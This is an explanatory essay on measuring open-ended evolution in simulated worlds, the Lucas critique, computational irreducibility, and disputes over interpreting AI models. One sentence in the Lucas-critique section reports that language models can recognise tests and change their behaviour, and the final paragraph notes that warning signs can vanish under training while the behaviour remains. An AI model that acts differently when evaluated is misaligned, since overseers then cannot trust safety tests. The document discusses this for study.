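In Evita, short computer programs live on a grid and copy themselves into nearby squares. If no square is free, the new copy replaces one of the oldest neighbours. Programs affect one another only by taking up space, so the only way to do better is to copy faster.

In Bugs, agents look for food on a grid with 50 blocks of food, each 3 × 3 squares. An agent inherits a table that tells it how to move for each arrangement of food it senses. Successful agents hop around a fixed cycle of squares within one block. Two agents cannot share a square, so a cycle of n squares feeds at most n agents, and longer cycles outcompete shorter ones. This kind of improvement cannot continue past a cycle of nine squares, because a block has only nine.

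John Holland, whose definition of complex adaptive systems appears in the first section, created Echo. Its agents carry strings of letters that determine whether they fight, trade or mate when they meet, so a trait's value depends on which other agents are around. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) tested Echo with an improved set of statistics.

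### How activity accumulates

The statistics assume that useful innovations last. Researchers first choose what to count as a component. Bedau and colleagues chose genotypes (complete sets of inherited instructions) for the simulated worlds and families (the groups above genus and species) for the fossils. A component's activity rises by one for every time step in which it exists, and no longer counts once the component dies out.

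Diversity is the number of components present, total activity is the sum of their activities, and mean activity is the total divided by the diversity. Here is a made-up example with three genotypes:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Activity of B | – | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| Activity of C | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Diversity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
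| Total activity | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Another statistic, new activity, includes only components whose activity has recently reached a threshold high enough to suggest that they are useful. Suppose the threshold is 3. At step 5, C has just reached it, while A passed it earlier and is no longer new. New activity is then C's activity divided by the diversity, or 3/2 = 1.5.

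A useless genotype can also last a long time by luck, so Bedau and colleagues gave each run of Echo a neutral shadow, a second population without selection. Whenever an agent is born in Echo, a random member of the shadow reproduces with the same mutation rate, and whenever an agent dies, a random member of the shadow dies too. If the shadow in the example also had a mean activity of 4 at step 5, there would be no evidence that selection had helped A and C to last. If it had 1.5, the remaining 2.5 would be a sign of adaptation. The shadow also sets the threshold for new activity. It serves the same purpose as the networks with random weights that researchers use to check interpretability methods.

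After this correction, the statistics sort systems into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2. Bounded adaptive activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3. Unbounded adaptive activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

"Unbounded" here means that the highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. Diversity that grew with the logarithm of time would count as bounded, even though it would increase forever.

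### Comparing simulations with fossils

In Evita and Bugs, most of the improvement came early, and the populations then drifted among genotypes that were about equally good. Echo's class depended on its settings, but it never reached class 3. It was in class 1 when the mutation rate was near zero or near one, and in class 2 when mutation was moderate, interactions were frequent and the cost of living was high.

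For the fossil record, Bedau and colleagues used one database of 7,111 families of all kinds and another of 3,358 families of marine animals, starting from the Cambrian explosion more than 500 million years ago. Diversity rose strongly over the whole period despite mass extinctions, new families kept appearing, and mean activity levelled off. They therefore put life on Earth in class 3. They thought the simulated worlds fell short mainly because those worlds lacked organisms that create new ways of living for other organisms.

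Bedau and colleagues applied the same calculation to fossils as to simulations, but without a neutral shadow, because nobody can rerun the history of life without selection. They assumed instead that a family must have been well adapted to leave fossils at all. More fossils are available to study from recent periods than from older ones, which can make diversity appear to rise. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged this bias but did not correct for it.

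The fossil record might also show only an early stage of evolution. The 1997 study noted that the fossil record's total activity curve resembled the beginning of a Bugs run, before improvement stopped. The fossils are good evidence that life on Earth kept diversifying for much longer than these simulated populations kept improving, but no finite record can show that a quantity will grow without limit.

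### Simple worlds that seem to pass

In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), Maley built some deliberately simple worlds to see what it would take to reach class 3. In one, parasites spread across a grid of hosts that never change. Each parasite and each host has a string of 32 binary digits, and a parasite does better the more of its digits match its host's. Diversity, mean activity and new activity all grew until Maley stopped the runs, when parasites filled half the grid, so Maley counted the evolution as unbounded. But Maley wrote that nobody would be satisfied with this as open-ended evolution, because its results would never surprise anyone.

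Alastair Channon, who later worked on the same test, rejected Maley's claim for two reasons. The parasites had less new activity than their shadow, and Maley had studied them only while they were filling an empty grid. The first objection is strong because the shadow is meant to rule out such cases. The second may also apply to the fossil record. Maley argued that life on Earth is still in its growth phase because it leaves most of the available sunlight unused.

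In another of Maley's worlds, the hosts evolved as well. When a parasite became common, hosts evolved defences against it, so successful genotypes soon disappeared. Mean activity was lower than in the shadow, even though selection was strong. A statistic that increases with persistence can therefore fail to detect adaptation when organisms keep adapting to one another. Maley suggested also counting components that spread unusually fast.

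### Geb

Geb, Channon's own simulated world, provided stronger evidence. It is a grid of 20 × 20 squares that holds at most 400 agents. Each agent has a small neural network, which grows according to rules in the agent's genes and receives signals from the networks of nearby agents. The network can make the agent turn, move forward, mate with the agent in front of it or kill that agent. Channon set no goal for the agents, so all selection comes from what they do to one another.

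In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Channon reported that Geb was the first artificial system to pass the test without continuing human involvement. The components were parts of the growth rules that agents were using. In a typical run of six million steps, with more than 580 million births, new activity stayed positive and mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow.

Geb passed in a different way from life on Earth. Its diversity was bounded, partly because the world was small, and its total activity grew because components lasted longer and longer. Channon therefore extended class 3 to include systems with unbounded mean activity. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this possibility but never observed it.

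Channon then looked for weaknesses in the test and found two. After a long run, the shadow population had little in common with the real one, so it was no longer a fair comparison. And if diversity is bounded, a single component that never dies out can raise mean activity forever. Median activity avoids this second problem, but Geb's median activity seemed to be bounded after Channon subtracted the shadow's. The 2001 paper says the results "cannot be considered conclusive".

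*Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006) describes a stricter version. Every 1,000 steps, the program records which components are present and then resets the shadow to match the real population. A component gains a point if it has survived in Geb but not in the shadow, and loses one if the reverse is true. For example, a component present in Geb at ten successive checks, but lost from the shadow before three of them, has an activity of 3 instead of 10. With this version, median activity grew throughout a typical run, and Geb passed again. Five of the 20 runs were exceptions. In three, the population almost died out, and in the other two, it stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

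### A richer world or a weak test

There are two reasons to think the stricter test is hard to pass by accident. If Geb's agents lived and died at random, their activity minus the shadow's would be as likely to fall as to rise. Channon also reports that two other researchers, Stout and Spector, tried and failed to pass the test with systems they had deliberately made unlifelike.

The evidence that Geb's world keeps getting richer is weaker. Channon could explain the first successful species, whose members turned in circles while trying to mate and kill, and some rivals that turned to face them. Many of the rivals' networks were too hard to understand in detail, and Channon could say only that later species resembled earlier ones but were different. The statistics show that selection kept finding components that lasted, but not whether the agents' behaviour became more complex or more interesting.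 An agent's network has at most 20 neurons, so Geb might be a good place to try newer interpretability methods.

According to Channon (2019), in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, no other system had passed the stricter test by then. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* attributes one failure, the bounded diversity of a simulated ecosystem called Ecolab, to mutations that preserve how densely the species are connected.

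In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) ran a world of predators and prey 20 times, for two million steps each. They used values of inherited traits, such as a speed of 3, as components. Total activity seemed unbounded in eight runs, bounded in four and unclear in eight, but none of the runs passed once they took the shadow into account. New activity was mostly zero, and median activity fell below zero, so a typical trait value had more often survived only in the shadow than only in the real population.

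This could be another case of the problem Maley found. Predators in this world recognise prey by their trait values, so a value that becomes common may attract predators that can detect it. De Pinho and Sinapayen also point out that whole individuals or species might be better components than trait values. They add that they judged by eye whether the curves were bounded.

### Searching for lifelike worlds with an image model

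Activity statistics require researchers to decide in advance what the components are. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by judging worlds by their appearance. Its method, ASAL, mainly uses CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP turns each image or text into a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to an image and a caption that describes it.

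ASAL can search for three things:

- **A target.** The researcher describes a scene, such as "a caterpillar", and the program adjusts the world's settings until its images match the description. When the targets were "one cell" and then "two cells", it found a neural cellular automaton with a cell that divides.
- **Lasting novelty.** The program looks for worlds that keep producing images unlike their earlier ones.
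- **Variety.** The program collects worlds that look as different from one another as possible.

To measure lasting novelty, the program compares each frame with all earlier frames from the same run and finds the most similar one:

novelty = 1 − similarity to the closest earlier frame

If three frames have closest matches with similarities of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, their novelties are 0.10, 0.05 and 0, which average 0.05. A pattern that alternates between two images has no novelty from the third frame onwards.

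Kumar and colleagues calculated this score for all 262,144 Life-like automata, the family of rules that Guo and Liu used. They ran each rule for 2,048 steps from 256 random starts on a 64 × 64 grid and compared 32 frames from each run. The Game of Life was in the top 5%.

### How well the scores were checked

The Game of Life's high rank is encouraging, because people have found it interesting for decades. But 5% of the rules is about 13,000, so thousands of rules may rank above it, and Kumar and colleagues did not ask people whether those rules were more interesting.

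They also compared three automata: the Game of Life, one that scored well with CLIP, and one that scored well with raw pixels instead. The automaton that scored well with CLIP changed the most over time, but they measured the change with CLIP, so this is not independent evidence. In a separate test on the search for variety, they replaced CLIP with DINOv2, a model trained only on images, or with raw pixels. Judged again by eye, CLIP's results seemed slightly more varied than DINOv2's, and both seemed much more varied than those from pixels.

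Kumar and colleagues use CLIP as a stand-in for a human observer, so the scores depend on what CLIP can detect. CLIP processes one still image at a time, and two worlds that produce the same images get the same score even if they work in completely different ways. The images may also change for reasons unrelated to evolution. Kumar and colleagues left neural cellular automata out of the novelty search because they suspected that these were flexible enough to score well without any meaningful structure.

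The novelty score also measures only whether a world keeps looking new for 2,048 steps, so a high score doesn't show that the world is open-ended. Every run must eventually repeat itself, because a 64 × 64 grid of two-state cells has a finite number of states and the rule is deterministic.

### Later searches

Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, added a second model, Gemma-3, which takes a video of the world produced by each search and generates a target for the next search. They tried this with nine starting prompts in Lenia, a version of the Game of Life with continuous space, time and cell states.

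When each search aimed only at the latest target, the average novelty score rose by 0.009 ± 0.004 between the first world and the eighth. This is a noticeable increase relative to the overall average of 0.052, but nine prompts are too few to be confident about it. When each search had to match all the targets so far, the score rose by only 0.002, which could easily be chance.

Gemma-3 also introduced its own bias by repeatedly suggesting biological themes. For example, it proposed "pulsating bioluminescence" after "a pepperoni pizza". Baid and colleagues recommend using models that can process several frames together, and measures that do not depend on CLIP.

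*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for worlds that differ in evolutionary activity, in how far their data can be compressed, and in how matter is distributed at different scales. The search does not use a vision-language model. The worlds run on Flow-Lenia, a version of Lenia in which the total amount of matter stays constant and each piece of matter carries its own rules, which can mutate and spread.

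Their measure of evolutionary activity gives more weight to fast growth, much as Maley had suggested. Whenever a set of rules increases its share of the matter between two checks, the program squares the increase and adds it to the total. A jump from 10% to 30% adds 0.2² = 0.04. The same growth in 20 steps of one percentage point adds only 20 × 0.01² = 0.002, so slow random drift adds little. The total also depends on how often the program checks, because an extra check at 20% would split the jump in two and halve its contribution to 0.02.

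The search found a much wider range of worlds than random sampling did. However, *The Artificial Experimentalist* (2026) points out that such searches cannot intervene in a running simulation, so they cannot respond to what happens in it.

Michel and colleagues also took a varied selection of the worlds they had found and reran them at six sizes and for seven lengths of time. Although the rules were the same, some of the larger worlds formed structures bigger than the entire grid used in the original search.

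## Why results from toy worlds can fail in complex adaptive systems

Elementary cellular automata have six properties that make them easy to analyse:

- **Fixed rule.** The way the parts respond to one another never changes.
- **Identical parts.** Every part follows the same rule.
- **Full observation.** An analyst can record everything that affects the outcome.
- **Stable conditions.** The system's surroundings or inputs stay much as they were when the analyst collected the data.
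- **Known objects.** There is a complete answer key for what the tool should find.
- **No reaction.** Measuring the system, or acting on the results, does not change how it behaves.

The table shows how well these assumptions held in one of the harder systems from each of the nine cases:

| System | Fixed rule | Identical parts | Full observation | Stable conditions | Known objects | No reaction |
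|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated weather (filters) | Kept | Partly | Partly | Partly | Broken | Kept |
| Photograph classifiers (attribution methods) | Kept | Broken | Kept | Partly | Broken | Kept |
| Simulated orbits (prediction) | Kept | Partly | Partly | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Other AI models (research by AI agents) | Kept | Broken | Partly | Kept | Broken | Doubtful |
| Game of Life seen through two sensors (glider detection) | Kept | Kept | Broken | Kept | Kept | Kept |
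| The 6502 chip (neuroscience methods) | Kept | Partly | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Language models (interpretability methods) | Kept | Broken | Kept | Partly | Broken | Doubtful |
| Living cells (gene network inference) | Partly | Broken | Broken | Broken | Partly | Doubtful |
| The fossil record (evolutionary statistics) | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Partly | Kept |

Some of these entries are debatable. The 6502's transistors are all of one type, for example, but their wiring differs. The chemistry of a living cell never changes, but the links between its genes depend on the cell's type.

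Six of the nine systems lacked a complete answer key, while only two had a rule that changed. The 6502 met nearly all the assumptions, yet the neuroscience methods explained little about it, so meeting the assumptions did not guarantee success. Living cells and the fossil record, both products of adaptation, broke the most assumptions.

### When people act on a relationship

A relationship in past data may depend on how people behaved under an earlier policy, so it can disappear when a government bases a new policy on it and people adapt. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976.

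In *Lucas Critique*, Ljungqvist (2018) gives the Phillips curve as the classic example. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Some economists inferred that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting permanently higher inflation.

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, used a simple model to show why this might not work. Each firm sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When its price rises unexpectedly, the firm cannot tell whether demand for its product has grown or all prices have gone up, so it produces a little more in case demand has grown. For the whole economy, this gives

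output above trend = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose s is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2%, so firms expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1% above trend. An economist with many years of such data would find a reliable link between inflation and output. But if the government holds inflation at 4%, firms come to expect 4%, and the gain becomes 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0.

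The number s can change too. In Lucas's model, it is proportional to

variance of relative prices ÷ (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

If the two variances are equal, this fraction is 1/2. If the variance of the general price level triples, the fraction falls to 1/4, because firms attribute most of any price change to inflation. The same surprise then raises output by only half as much.

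Expectations can greatly change a policy's effect. Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. A temporary credit, unlike a permanent one, gives firms a reason to buy before it ends. With Lucas's figures, switching on a credit that firms expect to be brief increases investment about seven times as much as switching on one they expect to last. If the credit is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. Lucas assumed that firms adjust within a year and expected a smaller ratio with realistic delays.

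Lucas accepted that economists' models made good short-term forecasts, partly because forecasters kept correcting them for recent errors. But he argued that this success was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. The Phillips curve in the example would forecast well every year until the policy changed. Lucas still thought economists had some chance of working out how people would respond if a government followed a clear rule that people understood.

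Economists still disagree about how much the critique matters. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) describes a 2005 study that found it had only modest importance for models of monetary policy. According to a 2001 study, a common test could not detect the problem in small samples. Another interpretation is that the measured Phillips curve became flatter because central banks got better at stabilising inflation. Similarly, a good thermostat runs the heating harder on cold days to keep a room at 20 degrees, so a record of the room shows no link between heating and temperature.

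*Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) reports that many studies have found changes over time in the parameters of economic models. Not all of these changes support Lucas's explanation, because new technology can also alter an economy, as Lucas pointed out.

Large language models, too, can recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, which makes safety tests less reliable (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*).

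### Compensation and history

When an analyst removes a part to find out what it does, other parts may take over some of its work. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a language model in which one layer compensated after researchers disabled another, an attention layer. Suppose the disabled layer normally adds 3 points to the score of the correct answer, and a later layer adds 2 extra points when the first is missing. The score falls by only 1 point, so the test measures a third of the disabled layer's usual contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect compensation in several models, so removing a part may still show that it matters but understate how much.

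Removing several parts together can reveal this kind of backup, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A system with 20 parts has 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. *Not playing around*, an essay in The Transmitter defending toy models in neuroscience, describes how researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron, where they could understand the problem, to show that silencing one neuron or connection at a time gives an inaccurate picture of how a network works. They developed a way to silence combinations of parts and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

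A system's history can also affect how it responds. Two runs of the Game of Life that reach the same grid will continue identically, however they got there. Stephen Wolfram points out on the website of his book *A New Kind of Science* that people, by contrast, remember earlier inputs, and these memories can change their train of thought, so the same input may not produce it again. Firms that have seen one tax credit expire may likewise respond differently to the next. Lucas thought it might be impossible to work out what firms had expected of the American tax credit of 1962, because it was so new.

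This is partly a problem of observation. If an analyst could record every memory, the system's present state would include the relevant history. The Game of Life would also seem to depend on its history if the analyst could see only half the grid, because hidden cells changed by earlier events would affect the visible ones.

### Systems that have to be run

Prediction can be difficult even with a fixed rule and full observation, but some rules let us predict the outcome without running the automaton. Under rule 128, a cell is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1. A block of 1s therefore loses one cell from each end at every step, and a block of 1,000 disappears after 500 steps.

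Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting their behaviour takes almost as many steps as the systems themselves take. Analysing the rule of such a system more cleverly would not make the prediction much faster.

Predicting a system also takes computation. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) bases its argument on physical systems that can act as general-purpose computers. If another computer could always predict such a system in far fewer steps, the system could be set up to run that shortcut on itself. It would then have to finish in fewer steps than it takes, which is impossible. Rule 110 and the Game of Life can both carry out any computation, so they are irreducible, meaning that no shortcut can always predict them in far fewer steps. For most other automata that look complicated,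 irreducibility is a conjecture.

Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* concludes that an easy theory is impossible for almost any behaviour that seems complex. If this is right, an analysis tool could recover a system's exact rule and still leave people unable to predict much of its behaviour. But Wolfram's 1985 paper accepts that simpler computations can answer some questions about computationally irreducible systems.

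### Simpler rules at larger scales

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such questions. They tried to coarse-grain each elementary automaton, which means replacing it with a simpler one that describes its large-scale behaviour.

They divide the row into blocks of N cells and summarise each block with one symbol. They then look for a new rule B that predicts the summaries. If A is the original rule and P is the summary, the requirement is

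P(row after N steps of A) = one step of B applied to P(row)

For every starting row, running the original automaton and then summarising must give exactly the same result as summarising first and then running the new one.

Rule 146 looks random, and researchers suspect that it is irreducible. It produces a 1 from the patterns 111, 100 and 001, and a 0 from the rest. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three, writing 1 for a block of three 1s and 0 for any other block:

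```
          rule 146                summary
start     000 111 111 111 000     0 1 1 1 0
step 1    001 011 111 110 100
step 2    010 001 111 100 010
step 3    101 010 111 010 101     0 0 1 0 0
```

The summaries follow rule 128, the simple rule from the previous example. Under rule 146, three adjacent 1s can come only from five adjacent 1s one step earlier, those five only from seven a step before that, and those seven only from nine. A full block therefore survives three steps only if it and both its neighbours were full, which is the condition in rule 128.

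Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image or colour-swapped equivalents. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether these rules have no simpler version or whether their search was too small to find one.

A simplified version of a system may be exact but give very little information about it. From a random start with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, about one block in eight contains only 1s. After three steps of rule 146, only one in 512 does, and after six steps, one in 32,768. Rule 128 soon predicts an almost blank row, while the detailed pattern under rule 146 remains as complicated as before.

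Rule 110 has an even less informative summary. It can never produce the pattern 01010, so a summary that marks only blocks of this kind is all 0s after the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, acknowledge that this might seem trivial. They give a better example, a 14-state automaton that can carry out any computation. Its four-state summary tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the rest. However, the automaton's designers had left part of its rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by having the cell stay unchanged, as it does under the summary's rule. Their choice may have made the summary easier to find.

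*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that merging every state into one also passes tests of consistency. A useful summary has to preserve something people want to know. Rule 184, a simple model of single-lane traffic, has such a summary. If a 1 is a car and a 0 is an empty stretch of road, blocks of two cells can be empty, half full or full. These correspond roughly to open road, flowing traffic and jams, and a three-state rule predicts how they change.

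*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) concludes that irreducibility depends on the level of description. This is right for many practical questions, such as what the pressure of a gas will be. But a simple answer to a large-scale question does not make the detailed question easier. Knowing that 01010 never appears in rule 110 does not help someone find the state of one particular cell after a million steps.

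*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) links the concepts an observer needs to the observer's computing power. Someone with unlimited computing power could predict the Game of Life from its rule alone. An observer who cannot run every step needs another description, which is why the concept of a glider is useful.

Israeli and Goldenfeld could check each summary of their cellular automata because every cell follows the same known rule. Economists have no such rule to check against. The Phillips curve is a large-scale summary of many small decisions, and in Lucas's model it stops holding when firms change their expectations. A summary of an adaptive system may need to be checked again whenever the system's parts change.

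### How automata can be harder than nature

Toy worlds are not easier in every respect. Bostrom (2011), in *The Game of Life*, observes that structures in the Game of Life, unlike those in the real world, tend to be fragile and often dissolve when a single cell changes. For example, the glider from the first section turns into a motionless 2 × 2 square within two steps if it loses the live cell at its bottom left corner.

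This makes the Game of Life a severe test for tools that rely on approximation. One wrong cell can stop a glider from ever arriving, whereas a small error in a temperature usually has little effect on a forecast for the next hour.

Fragility helps methods that work by removing parts, because if removing a part destroys the whole pattern, the analyst can easily see that the part mattered. In a robust system, other parts may hide the damage, as in the language models that compensated for a missing layer. The Game of Life could therefore make a tool based on removing parts look better than it is, and a tool based on approximation look worse.

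### The dispute over AI models

John Wentworth, who worked on natural abstractions, warns that researchers do not know how well interpretability methods tested in toy environments will carry over, since real structures are certainly more complex and "might even be differently complex". If no toy environment has parts that compensate for one another, testing a tool in larger environments can show whether it works with more parts, but not whether it works with parts that compensate.

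Wentworth also thinks that an answer key requires an exact definition of what the tool is meant to find. Mathematics provides that definition for a network that does arithmetic, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a car or a goal to compare with what a tool finds in a large model.

In brain research, a finding that seemed general turned out to depend on how researchers had built their models. Grid cells are neurons that help animals navigate, and each fires at regularly spaced locations. In several studies, researchers reported similar activity in neural networks trained to keep track of their position, and concluded that it would emerge in any such network. The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) describes a test of more than 11,000 networks. Nearly 90% learned the task, but only about 10% of those developed activity like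 that of grid cells. This activity depended on design choices that do not match real brains. When the researchers made one of these choices more realistic, the networks still learned the task but the activity disappeared.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott go further than Wentworth. They argue that AI models are complex systems with huge numbers of weak connections, and that explaining them mechanism by mechanism is probably the wrong approach. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule of air, and psychologists do not explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons, a method called representation engineering.

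They give several reasons. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out nearly everything, including the unusual cases that matter most for safety. Models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that how the parts are organised matters more than any one part. They also judge the record of mechanistic research to be poor. In one case, researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in a single task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

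The argument about length is strong against a complete explanation of a model, but researchers often want to explain only one behaviour. A short, higher-level description would also leave out unusual cases, as the summary of rule 146 leaves out everything smaller than a full block. The layer-removal results show that lesions can mislead researchers, but they don't show that the mechanisms are impossible to understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend a method they have used in their own work. Their article predates the 2026 findings on neurons with one main function.

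High-level descriptions also need testing. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) says that a claim of emergence requires at least a compressed description that still predicts the system. Israeli and Goldenfeld had the low-level rule, so they could verify their descriptions exactly. Similarly, researchers who find a pattern of activity that seems to represent honesty could use the network's internal calculations to check when the pattern stops tracking honesty.

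Other researchers defend small-scale and mechanistic work, though not in direct reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott. The Transmitter's essay argues that researchers have learned general principles from toy models, such as how a few neurons can carry out logical operations, and that a method that fails on a toy is unlikely to work at scale. It also acknowledges that some phenomena appear only in large networks.

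Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, emphasise that AI models have an advantage over brains as objects of study, because researchers can observe a trained network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and change any part of the calculation. They agree that this access has not yet produced understanding. Their case for mechanistic research depends on a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well. Without that conjecture, they say, the project is intractable.

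### Whether a model with fixed weights is adaptive

In Holland's definition, the parts of a complex adaptive system must adapt or learn as they interact. A neural network arguably fits this during training, when its weights change in response to signals from other parts of the network. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, so the same input gives the same calculation, apart from any deliberate randomness. A trained model is therefore more like a very large automaton than an economy.

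According to the Lucas critique, an economist who sees only past behaviour may not know which relationships will survive a new policy. A researcher with a model's weights has the rule that produces its behaviour in every situation, including untested ones. The model can still behave differently in a test than in use, but the same weights produce both behaviours, and the researcher can examine how.

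A model can still adapt to its input without changing its weights. Guo and Liu's networks inferred unfamiliar rules from eight frames, and the agents that played ARC-AGI-3 kept notes on what they had learned. The layer that compensates for a missing one responds differently because it receives different signals, not because it has learned anything new, just as a cell in an automaton responds differently when its neighbours change.

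A system can adapt at a higher level even if the rule at its lowest level is fixed. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so someone could in principle build a pattern in it that learns from experience. Every cell would still follow Conway's rule, but an analyst studying the pattern would face many of the difficulties of analyzing an adaptive system.

The weights also stay fixed only until the next round of training. Developers retrain models in response to tests and complaints, and users change how they write requests as they learn what works. Together, the developers, users and successive models fit Holland's definition much better than a single trained model does. A mechanism that researchers find in one version may be missing from the next. If developers train against a known warning sign, the sign could disappear while the behaviour it indicated remains.
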